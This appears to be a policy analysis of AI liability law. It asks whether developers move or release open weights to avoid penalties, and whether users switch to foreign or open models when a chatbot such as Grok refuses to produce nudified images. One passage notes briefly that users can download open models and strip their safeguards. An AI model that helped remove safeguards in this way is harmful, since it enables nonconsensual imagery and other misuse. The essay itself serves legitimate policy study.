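No study appears to have isolated the effect of liability on an AI developer's choice of country or its decision to publish weights. The known cases provide little evidence that large companies do either to escape penalties. OpenAI remains in California despite lawsuits from nine states, and Anthropic listed its shares in the United States after its $1.5 billion settlement. Developers facing legal trouble have kept their headquarters in place and restricted features or delayed products in particular markets, as Apple and Meta did in Europe.

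This is roughly what one would expect, since a developer is exposed to liability where it has customers, and moving away from engineers, investors and computing power is expensive. Location matters more for liability over training data. Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Stability AI, a London company, had used computers elsewhere. Cheap and plentiful computing power is enough to explain that choice, though it turned out to have a legal advantage too.

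Developers publish weights for many reasons unrelated to penalties. A free model can win users quickly, build a company's reputation, attract researchers who want their work to be public, and weaken rivals that charge for their models. A developer short of computing power can also let users run the model on their own hardware. Any of these reasons could explain an open release that followed a new law.

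Meta's Llama models are one piece of evidence against the theory that developers can escape penalties by releasing open weights. When Meta was worried about European regulation, it withheld the weights of its image-reading models from Europe, so it evidently didn't think that releasing them would protect it.

The AI Act may eventually allow a better test of whether exemptions encourage open releases. Its exemption for open models doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A researcher could compare how often developers release open weights just below and just above that threshold. If the exemption matters, the share of open models should drop at the threshold, provided that developers don't train smaller models to stay under it.

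### Foreign open models as substitutes

Even when a developer stays and complies with a restriction, its users can avoid it by switching to a foreign model with open weights. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of many capable models, including an Alibaba model that edits images. Someone whose American chatbot refuses a request can download one of these models and remove its safeguards. An American court would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer without American assets, but it could collect them from an American business that used the model. That business would have saved on an American developer's fees but lost a supplier that might have shared the damages.

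Nudification tools don't depend on Chinese models. They typically use Stable Diffusion, from Britain, or Flux, from a German company, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. People have also published nearly 35,000 customised models that generate likenesses of real people. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), which studies the communities that make these images, warns that users in countries with lax laws can make up for lost activity in stricter countries.

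Restrictions can still help, because many people won't bother to switch tools. According to the Harvard Gazette interview *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026), people could still produce such images if Grok behaved like its competitors, but less easily. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted public requests for Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. After xAI added safeguards in January 2026, these requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Some people who stopped asking Grok may have moved to other tools, and the end of the news coverage probably explains part of the fall.

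To estimate how many Grok users switched to other tools, a researcher could compare visits to nudification sites and downloads of image-editing models in Minnesota and Wisconsin before, during and after Minnesota's two months of enforcement. If Grok's restrictions blocked 1,000 fake nudes and users made 300 of them with other tools, the law would still have prevented 700. The share prevented is likely to be smaller for rarer and more serious misuse. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up when the easiest tool refuses, but a criminal planning a cyberattack has much more reason to spend a day setting up another model.
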